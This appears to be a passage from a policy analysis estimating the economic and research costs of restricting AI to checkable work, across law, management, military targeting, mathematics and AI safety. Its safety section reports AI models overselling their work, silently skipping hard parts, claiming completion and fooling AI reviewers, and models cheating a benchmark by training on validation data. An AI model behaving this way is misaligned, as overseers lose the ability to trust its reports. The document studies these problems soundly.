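share of revenue removed = k × r_code + (1 − k) × r_other

The middle column of assumptions gives r_code as 25, 10 and 0 percent for the three rules, and r_other as 94.9, 54.5 and 21.2 percent. On revenue of 100 billion dollars, the losses in billions are:

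| Code's share of revenue | Machine-checkable rule | Quick-check rule | Professional-judgement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (same as its share of conversations) | 83 | 47 | 18 |
| 40% | 67 | 37 | 13 |
| 60% | 53 | 28 | 8 |
| 80% | 39 | 19 | 4 |

For Anthropic, a code share of 60 percent seems reasonable. Code would make up that share of tokens in chat and Cowork if the average coding conversation used about seven times as many tokens as the average of the rest, and Claude Code's own sessions would add to it. OpenAI earns much more from consumers, so this estimate uses a lower share of 20 percent, which is a guess. With these shares, the quick-check rule would remove 28 percent of Anthropic's revenue and 46 percent of OpenAI's. Sacra estimates Anthropic's annualised revenue in July at 65 billion dollars, which leaves roughly 35 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic would therefore lose about 18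 billion dollars a year and OpenAI about 16 billion. The combined loss of about 34 billion is the best central estimate these sources support, but a different guess about code could easily move it by 10 billion either way.

Anthropic is growing fast enough that losing 28 percent of its revenue looks manageable. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from 11.6 billion dollars in the second quarter of 2026 to 17 billion in the third. The rule would have cut third-quarter revenue to 12.2 billion, which is close to its level three months earlier.

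Anthropic's costs would not fall in line with its revenue. Its contracts for computing power run for years and require minimum payments however little of the capacity it uses (Fried 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). About 70 billion dollars of purchase and lease commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. Sacra estimates annualised revenue of 80 billion dollars for October, and a 28 percent cut would leave about 58 billion, less than those commitments. Anthropic had 147 billion dollars in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could have covered the shortfall for some time, but its investors had presumably not provided the money for that.

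The professional-judgement rule would cost far less, about 8 percent of revenue if code brings in 60 percent. A developer that banned professional judgement might still earn part of that 8 percent from customers who ignored the ban. Fried reports that 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms of service.

### Substitution and growth

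These estimates treat every forbidden request as a lost sale, but some customers would spend the money on permitted work instead. Anthropic was also short of computing power in 2026. It blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on capacity bought under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its long-term contracts. If the restriction freed some capacity, the company could drop its most expensive capacity or sell it to programmers. If permitted work replaced half of the lost sales, the central estimate would fall from 34 billion dollars to 17 billion. Losses could also exceed the estimates, because a law firm that can no longer get arguments from Claude may cancel its whole subscription, including the citation checks that the rule would allow.

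Customers might also switch to weaker models, because the restriction covers only frontier systems. Sacra lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 40 percent of the per-token price of Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger model. If the restriction did not cover Opus, and a customer moved a forbidden task from Fable to Opus and used the same number of tokens, Anthropic would lose 60 percent of its revenue from that task.

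These figures don't measure how much the work is worth to the people who use it. Productivity trials in law and management measure that better. The figures also leave out work that people would have given to AI later. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, shows how quickly AI can become able to do more work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators judge whether the results are at least as good as a human professional's. At launch, the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Someone estimating in autumn 2025 how much would be lost by forbidding such work would have concluded that it was close to nothing.

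Opus 5.5 scored about 21 percent in Anthropic's results, so a client forced to switch from Fable 5.2 to Opus would lose about 20 successful projects in 100 rather than 41. The index is probably a better guide to design and production work than to legal strategy, because its evaluators can compare each result with a finished human version, which a client who commissions new work doesn't have.

Forbidden work may also grow faster than permitted work. As Rijo notes, Anthropic stated in its filing that people had adopted Cowork faster than Claude Code at the same stage. Codex was spreading fastest outside engineering. Suppose code brings in 60 billion of 100 billion dollars this year, and that over the next year code sales double while all other sales quadruple. Total revenue would reach 280 billion dollars, and the quick-check rule would remove 35 percent of it, up from 28 percent. The annual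 loss would rise from 28 billion dollars to 99 billion.

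## What firms and governments would give up in law, management and strategy

Revenue is a poor measure of what hard-to-check work is worth, since a contract that costs a few dollars to draft can save or lose a client millions. Experiments that randomly assign access to AI come closer to measuring this value. In the experiments below, people kept the final decision, so a no-decision rule would have allowed everything they did and preserved all the gains. The gains show how much could be lost under an advice-only rule, which bars AI drafting, or a no-production rule.

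### Law

In a lawsuit, lawyers find relevant cases, read documents, draft filings and decide which arguments to make. A colleague can quickly confirm that a cited case exists, that the damages add up or that a contract clause matches the firm's template, but nobody can confirm in the same way that the client was right to settle.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, reports the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis. Law students given GPT-4 worked much faster, but their analysis was only slightly and inconsistently better.

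Two newer tools improved quality as well. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources first. Each of 127 law students completed two assignments with each tool and two with no AI, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, and the graders did not know which tool, if any, a student had used. The assignments, such as a memo for a partner or a nondisclosure agreement, were typical of a lawyer's first two years in practice. Productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 50 to 130 percent, so a job that took three hours would take between 1.3 and 2 hours.

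The tools did especially well on persuasive letters and on analysing complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. A no-production rule would forbid most of this use. If such tasks take a junior lawyer 900 hours a year without AI (an invented figure), a lawyer who gave up the tools would lose a saving of 300 to 500 hours a year. The graders could judge how well a student had written a letter, but not whether it would have persuaded the other side.

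An advice-only rule would keep some of this gain. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised trial with about 100 law students, in which one group used AI to synthesise the legal sources for a client's problem. That group did this 50 to 70 percent better than the others. Everyone then wrote an analysis without AI, and the students who had used it earlier still did better. Finally, everyone used AI to revise a memo, which often improved weak drafts but sometimes made strong ones worse. A ban on AI drafting might therefore do the best lawyers little harm, or even help them.

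Giving people an AI tool does not guarantee a gain either. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, randomly assigned 164 law students to take an exam with no AI, optional AI, or optional AI with about ten minutes of training. Optional AI alone did not improve their results. Compared with untrained access, training increased the share of students who used the AI from 26 to 41 percent and raised grades by 0.27 points, about a third of a letter grade.

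AI also helps with legal work that the restriction would still allow. When someone sued over a debt never responds, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff have to confirm that the paperwork meets a list of legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 such judgments from Los Angeles. They found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and another 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. Attorneys at that court must verify more than a dozen requirements in each case, and they spend an average of four minutes on it.

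The researchers built an assistant that gives a verdict on each requirement and quotes the passage it relied on. They had 66 law students review cases, with a random half of the reviews using the assistant. With it, students were 5.3 percentage points (6 percent) more accurate and took 25.9 percent less time. They caught most, but not all, of the assistant's wrong verdicts. The clearest time savings came on requirements that meant searching many pages for a date or an address, which a person can confirm much faster than find. Tracing the chain of companies that had owned the debt took more reasoning, and the time saved there was smaller and could have been due to chance.

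Current models do much more than the ones in those trials, but they rarely finish a whole legal assignment without a fault. Harvey, a legal AI company, publishes a benchmark in which an AI agent works through a client's files and produces documents, which are marked against a list of criteria. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ran 44 models on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. In November the top model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3 percent of the criteria overall, but every criterion on only 27 percent of tasks. The two figures are consistent if a typical task has about 35 criteria and the model misses them independently, since 0.963 to the power of 35 is about 0.27.

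The Gemini model cost about 11 dollars and took half an hour per task. That is little compared with the time a lawyer, who has no list of criteria to check, would need to find the one or two the model missed. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports Harvey's own results from May, on a different version of the test, where the best model completed 7.1 percent of tasks. Agents that checked a draft and then changed it did 1.5 points better on average, so AI review helps somewhat. But the benchmark covers only criteria that experts could list, and two other AI models grade the work.

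Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sorts AI's legal mistakes by how they can be caught. A free lookup tool can catch a citation to a case that does not exist. If the case is real, someone has to read it to see whether it supports the point. A citator, a service that tracks later rulings, shows whether a court has since overturned it. None of these checks catches a weak argument, which only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice. Hicks cites tests by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A single brief therefore contains both verifiable and hard-to-check work, often in the same paragraph.

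### Checkable work that nobody checked

Law's best-known AI failures are in the part of legal work that is easiest to check. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of such rulings, had found 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material by November 2026. Most involve people who represent themselves, but according to Hicks more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society looked at 114 cases involving lawyers and found that they came overwhelmingly from solo practices and small firms, which presumably have fewer people to check a filing.

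The number of new cases has begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and does not regard hallucinations as a major problem, given how many filings courts receive. Canadian figures look worse, though they stop in March 2026. Law360 Canada counted seven decisions that flagged fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. Both counts include only fakes that a judge or an opponent noticed.

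Lawyers at least have opponents with a reason to check their citations. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them.

Nobody checked these citations, though anyone could have done so in about a minute. A rule that permitted tasks only if someone could check them would have allowed all of them. To prevent such errors, the restriction has to require the check, which adds work even to permitted tasks. Each check takes little time, but the lawyers and scientists who skipped it evidently thought it worth avoiding.

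The legal work that the restriction would forbid may be the work for which lawyers least want AI. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people who work in public defence in the United States. The interviewees saw the most promise for AI in reviewing evidence, such as large volumes of digital records, and the least in courtroom work and defence strategy. The sample is small. The interviewees were also partly reacting to tools they found unsatisfactory, so their view could change as the tools improve.

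### Management

Managers decide whom to hire and promote, how to divide up work and what to charge. Software can confirm that a budget adds up or that a rota respects the legal limit on hours, but it can't show how a candidate passed over for promotion would have done in the job.

Hiring in bulk is easier to study, because thousands of decisions produce results within weeks. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested AI voice agents as job interviewers. They worked with a recruitment firm on 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE (2025), a recruitment news site. Applicants were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, the AI or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and made the hiring decisions.

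Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer, and the people hired were no less productive. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) adds that job starts rose by 18 percent and retention after 30 days by 17 percent, although professional recruiters had predicted worse results from the AI. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain mostly to the more consistent structure of the AI's interviews, which gave recruiters more useful information about each applicant.

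Recruiters needed about twice as long to review notes from AI interviews as notes from human ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. In a hypothetical case where a human interview takes 20 minutes and its review takes 5, using the AI would double the review to 10 minutes but still save the recruiter 15 minutes per applicant. The saving would disappear in a job where reviewing a human interview took as long as conducting it.

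This experiment shows a gap in the definition of verifiable work. A recruiter cannot check, before making an offer, that the AI has drawn out the right facts about one applicant. But a firm that hires thousands of people can find out whether the AI interviews better on average, and can keep testing it. A regulator could reasonably permit a task on that basis. That reasoning would not cover the choice of a finance director, which a firm makes once in several years and may never be able to assess.

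Advice on how to run a business has a less encouraging record. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a field experiment in Kenya with more than 600 small business owners. According to Columbia Business School, half of them received an assistant that ran on GPT-4. These owners could ask it about any problem in the business. The assistant had no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent.

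The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* attributes the losses to weaker owners following generic or misleading suggestions that they lacked the judgement to filter out. An advice-only rule relies on that judgement, and it would have permitted the whole experiment, including the harm. A no-production rule would have protected the weaker owners but denied the stronger ones their gains.

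Whether that would be a net loss depends on whether one looks at total income or at how many owners gain and lose. If the two groups are the same size and earn the same, a 15 percent gain and a 10 percent loss average out to a gain of 2.5 percent. If the stronger owners earn three times as much, total income rises by nearly 9 percent, but half the owners are still worse off. These subgroup estimates are shaky, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. A better model would presumably give bad advice less often, which would most help the people who can't recognise it.

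### Strategy

Strategy has the weakest evidence of the three fields, and much of the weakness comes from small samples. Suppose AI advice raises a company's chance of succeeding in a new market from 50 to 60 percent, a very valuable improvement. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 385 market entries with the advice and 385 without it. Few companies enter more than a handful of markets in a decade, and each entry takes years to succeed or fail.

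Researchers who cannot wait for the outcome often ask experts to rate the work. ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds* reports one such comparison in legal education, where many questions have several defensible answers. Law professors flagged 3.5 percent of the AI's answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12 percent of other professors' answers. This is good evidence about tutoring, because professors know the material and can spot a misleading explanation. A panel rating a plan to enter the Brazilian market knows much less about what will happen, and may reward a memo for being confident and well organised. AI developers train models partly on what human raters like, so a panel's approval is weaker evidence for an AI's plan than for a person's.

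Checklists avoid some of this problem. An examiner can confirm that a plan sets out its costs, names the main competitors and considers how they might respond. A company could still have the AI do this much under the restriction, which would be useful. But a plan can cover every item and still get the competitors' response wrong.

Business results are a better test, where researchers can get them. In a field experiment with 515 high-growth start-ups, researchers told some of the firms how other companies had reorganised production around AI. Those firms found 44 percent more uses for AI than the rest, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

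A 1.9-fold difference in revenue is very large, but the experiment tested whether firms benefit from learning where to use AI, and does not isolate the value of AI's strategic advice. Some of the gain may have come from product development, which at a start-up often means writing software, and the restriction would largely allow that. Start-up revenue also varies widely, so a few very successful firms can raise the average. The result makes it plausible that a ban on strategic use would be expensive for young companies, but it can't be used to estimate how expensive.

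### Courts, intelligence and war

Governments do all these kinds of work themselves. The Los Angeles court in the default judgment trial handles up to 30,000 requests a year, and Worledge and colleagues estimate that more than a thousand of the resulting judgments may be wrong. The court could still use AI to find those errors under the restriction, because staff can look up each quoted passage.

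Deciding a disputed case is different because judges sometimes have good reasons to depart from a rule, and lawyers disagree about when those reasons are good enough. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes work by the law professor Eric Posner in which AI models, unlike human judges, applied the governing rules with complete consistency. A test that counted departures from the rules would rank the AI first, but Posner suggested that this consistency might be a weakness. Law students also tend to apply rules rigidly, and few people would want them as judges.

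In intelligence work, AI can translate intercepted messages or count the vehicles in a satellite image, and a second analyst can confirm the result. A forecast that those vehicles will be used in an invasion is harder to check. If the government acts on it and no invasion follows, nobody can be sure whether the forecast was wrong or the response prevented the invasion. A no-production rule would leave these forecasts to people, who face the same difficulty but work more slowly.

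Military planners have a much stronger reason to want speed. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, a targeting system from the data company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

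Accounts of the cause differ. Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he had said that month that a human makes the final decision.

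If a human did make the final decision at Minab, the operation already complied with a no-decision rule, and the rule did not protect the school. A person who has to approve a target every minute or two can do little more than accept what the system presents. But with enough analysts, proper checks might still have been possible at that pace. If an analyst needed an hour to confirm that the information on a target was current, 125 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. A large military could manage that, although new images of a site might take longer to get.

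People can also check whether a building is now a school. If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, the error at Minab was much more like a fake citation than a bad legal strategy, because someone could have found it beforehand but no one did. It is hard to check which targets are worth striking at all, or whether a fast campaign shortens a war or widens it.

Maven's value to the United States is harder to establish than its speed. The figure of 1,000 targets comes with no estimate of how many the same planners would have struck without Maven, or how many of the strikes served a purpose. How much a state would lose by giving up such a system would also depend on whether its rivals gave up theirs, which is partly why the United States and China have begun to talk about military AI.

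### The case that the loss is small

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose economic effects will take decades to arrive. They distinguish progress in AI methods from turning those methods into products, which is slower, and from changing how people and organisations work, which is slower still. Even if a better model appears overnight, a hospital or a court needs years to learn when to trust it, because mistakes there are serious and it can't learn by making thousands of them.

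Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions have good reason to be cautious. A tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

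A related argument about law is that it is easy to test whether AI sorts legal requests into the right category, but the tasks that would change the profession most are the ones where reasonable lawyers disagree. On this view, careful institutions would give up little, because the restriction mostly forbids what they would avoid anyway.

Company surveys seem consistent with this. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 percent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit. In McKinsey's November 2025 report, the share was 39 percent and most respondents put the effect at less than 5 percent of profit, according to the Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard. If each of those 39 percent had gained a full 5 percent, the average gain across all the companies would have been about 2 percent, and only part of that would have come from hard-to-check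 work.

But profit is a poor measure of what the restriction would cost. If every law firm halves the time it takes to draft a contract, competition will probably push fees down, and the firms may end up no more profitable. Their clients would still benefit from the lower fees, and they would lose that benefit under a no-production rule.

Gains can also take years to show up in a company's accounts. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used US Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 to study manufacturers that adopted AI for industrial purposes. Productivity and profitability fell at first and rose later, a pattern economists call a J-curve, and older businesses had the largest early losses. Factories in 2021 are an imperfect guide to law firms in 2026, but both have to reorganise work before they benefit from a new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of electricity, which did not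 show up in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after the first power station. An estimate based on factory profits ten years after that station opened would have understated the cost of banning electric motors.

Caution has also been less consistent than the essay predicts. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that generative AI accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of American working hours in August 2024. Lawyers, supposedly a cautious profession, have taken it up quickly since then. Hicks cites a summer 2026 survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Maven is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, since few uses are more consequential than choosing bombing targets. The safety limits they describe depend on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a medical device off the market,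 and no comparable regulator can stop an army from using its software.

Slow adoption reduces the losses from the restriction in its first years, and is probably the best argument for trying it early. A company that had not yet reorganised around AI would lose little from a two-year ban on strategic use, but under a ten-year ban it would lose the gains it expected from reorganising.

The quality of the evidence varies a good deal from field to field. In the table, confidence means how well the measured gain predicts what people would lose if they stopped using current AI for that work.

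| Field | Measured gain | Checkable part | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal drafting and analysis | Productivity up 50–130% on five of six tasks, with better quality | Citations, quotations, arithmetic, clauses against a template | Moderate: several randomised trials, but with students and older models |
| Court review of default judgments | Accuracy up 5.3 percentage points, time down 25.9% | Nearly all of it | Moderate: one trial, with students in place of court staff |
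| Hiring | Offers up 12%, job starts up 18%, 30-day retention up 17% | Results across many hires, after the fact | High for entry-level jobs, low for senior ones |
| Business advice | No clear average effect; weak performers nearly 10% worse, strong ones perhaps 15% better | Arithmetic, prices, legal requirements | Low: uncertain subgroup results from an old model |
| Company strategy | Revenue 1.9 times as high among start-ups that learned how others used AI | Market data, financial calculations | Low: the gain from strategic advice is not separate |
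| Military targeting | More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, with no comparison | Whether information about a site is current | Very low |

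## What research would lose and what it would keep

Researchers choose a question, decide which experiments or lines of argument might answer it, carry them out and check what they find. The amount of this work that AI could still do under the restriction depends on the field. The table assumes a no-production rule.

| Stage | Mathematics | Machine-learning research | Conceptual research, including much AI safety work |
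|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Choosing the approach or experiments | Permitted, because only the finished proof matters | Depends on whether the rule covers each proposal or only the final result | Forbidden |
| Producing the result | Permitted | Permitted where tests or a score exist | Forbidden |
| Checking the result | Permitted | Mostly permitted | Little beyond citations and arithmetic |

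### Proofs

Mathematics would keep the most. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He had worked with internal Claude models (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read nonstop at a line a second, but the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions by computer and described the checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

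In a ranking of open problems by how often papers mention them, djbinder found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

These results fit an older claim about proof-only AI. In his dialogue, Yudkowsky granted that such a system could advance some fields of mathematics by decades, but called it useless against the danger from other AI systems. The first part now looks right, and none of the solved problems contradicts the second. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct application for any of the 372 results that OpenAI had released that October, but had no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in the papers.

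People still supplied the problems, but their part in finding the proofs varied. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). OpenAI said that a single agent had produced almost all of its October results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge how much the prompts helped, because OpenAI published them for only ten of the proofs. The restriction would permit either way of working, because a bad approach produces no proof and so nobody needs to check the approach separately.

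The restriction would still hold some results back. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean certificate. By 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Mathematicians would have to read and check the results without a complete certificate, about 216 in all. If each took a specialist two weeks (an invented figure), the work would take one person about eight years.

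Even a specialist may be unable to understand some of the papers. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University, who says a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He thought the paper so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. A rule requiring a Lean proof would make OpenAI do more of this work before publishing. That seems a modest burden for a company whose models can already write such proofs.

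### Experiments

A bad idea for a proof wastes some computing time, but a bad machine learning experiment can tie up expensive chips for days, so skill in choosing experiments is worth a lot.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured that skill separately from programming. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test, which they call the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent writes the program, runs it on one H100 (a high-end Nvidia chip) and reports what happened. The Researcher then draws conclusions and proposes another experiment. This repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Every Researcher works with the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, so a better result should reflect better choices.

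Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same limits and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best expert attempt on each task became the baseline. A model's score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert used 20 hours of computing time and the model used 10, the score is 2.

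Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means that a series of experiments that takes ten weeks when Opus chooses them would take 23 weeks when the best expert chooses them. An average Opus run cost $282, including the coding agent and the chip, while an average expert run cost $9,123.

The expert runs closely resemble the research the restriction would still allow, since a person chose the experiments and an AI carried them out. The 2.3 figure is therefore a fairly direct estimate of what research would lose under a strict rule at this stage, at least for tasks like these.

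To check a proposed experiment in advance, a supervisor would have to predict its result, but experiments are run because nobody can do that reliably. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given a description of each and the scores of earlier ones. A simple forecast is that the next score will equal the last. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of that forecast and the limit imposed by random variation.

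Scoring an experiment's result doesn't fully settle whether the experiment was a good choice. A failed experiment may have been worth running because it ruled out a plausible idea, and nobody finds out what a different experiment would have shown. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a model six times on each task to measure the quality of its choices, and they still could not say whether Opus 5.5's advantage was slight or fourfold.

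A regulator could avoid this problem by checking only the end product. TasteVal's tasks all end in something a program can score in minutes on data the Researcher has not seen. If the regulator let the AI choose experiments freely and tested only the result, as with a proof, AI research of this kind would lose very little.

But a score is much weaker evidence than a proof. Some models in the study cheated, most often by training on the validation data, and the researchers needed an AI auditor and manual review to catch them. A trained model can also score well and still have a fault that the score does not measure, such as a tendency to deceive its users. A badly understood model may do more harm than a badly chosen experiment, which does little.

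Real research also rarely has such a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and no expert tried them with the scoring method hidden, so people might have done worse too. Still, research without a clear measure would probably lose less from the restriction than the headline figure implies, because the models' advantage may be smaller there.

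The study also does not show that a ban would deprive the world of many original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by how new they were, and it found none with a component that was not already in the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. The AI and the experts both mostly combined published methods, and Opus 5.5 did so faster.

### Questions

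TasteVal's Researchers all received their questions ready-made. Choosing a question is harder to measure, and models seem to be worse at it.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which were which. They preferred the research designs of almost every frontier model released since January 2026 to Snyder's, but often found the models' questions much less valuable. The human graders also did not consistently agree on which questions were good, so it is unclear what a model would have to do to improve.

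In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) evaluated models' research proposals without graders. They had models read the literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This measures how well a model anticipates other researchers, though, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would score badly.

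Research would therefore lose little at present if AI were kept out of this stage. But people would have to supply all the questions for machines that answer them very quickly. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warns that good open problems may become scarce because AI is using up the existing stock. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding some very distant digit of pi, but almost none of these would teach anyone anything. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) goes further and imagines, but does not predict, a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and progress stalls anyway. If a shortage of good questions does start to limit progress, the restriction would make the shortage worse just as AI learned to ask good ones.

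### The safety objection

AI safety has more to lose than other fields, because much of its work is conceptual and its deadline may be close. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expects competition to make it ever harder for developers to avoid leaving decisions to AI. He also argues that people will be unable to control a hostile system beyond some level of capability. AI would then have to do nearly all the work of making its successors safe, handle outside dangers such as rival projects, and make strategic decisions such as when to build something more powerful.

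Most of this work is hard to check. Greenblatt wants systems that do it well anyway, but the restriction would keep AI from doing it. Developers would learn less about making AI trustworthy at such work, and might eventually have to rely on AI for it without having tried it on anything similar.

The restriction could also favour making AI more powerful over making it safe. A drop in a model's error rate is easy to verify, so AI could keep helping with that. A prediction about whether a training method will teach a future model to deceive people is much harder to verify, so researchers would have to do that work at human speed.

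Greenblatt also provides some of the best evidence in favour of the restriction. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models oversold their work, skipped the harder parts of large tasks and then said they had finished. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small project that involved reproducing a published experiment, it often left out substantial parts without saying so. These faults were most common on difficult work that no program could easily check. On conceptual and writing tasks, the models seemed to barely try.

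Having a second AI review the work helped in simple cases, but misleading write-ups sometimes fooled the reviewer, even when Greenblatt had told it what kind of cheating to look for. Runs in which the first AI cheated could look better to the reviewer than runs that achieved more without cheating. Greenblatt thinks the main cause is training that rewards work for looking good.

This is the experience of one researcher who uses the models in an unusual way, and Anthropic has since replaced both models. Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is almost as hard as doing it.

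Later tests of research judgement give some support to this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred, using only 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong views. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Other researchers agreed with them 77 percent of the time. Agreement among researchers was only 53 percent before they discussed the proposals and the authors selected the clearest cases.

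METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included some judgement-heavy tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

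If AI help with conceptual safety work is this poor, forbidding it takes little away from research for now. The loss will grow as the models improve. A regulator may find it hard to tell when that has happened, because the tests depend on the opinions of experts, who often disagree.

### Starting with the safety work people can check

Carlsmith suggests a way to get AI's help with safety without trusting it on everything at once. Much safety research is experimental, and people can evaluate that work about as well as other science. Developers could first have AI do a huge amount of this research, and use the research to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, they could train a model on questions whose answers people can easily check, then measure how honestly it answers harder questions that researchers already know the answers to.

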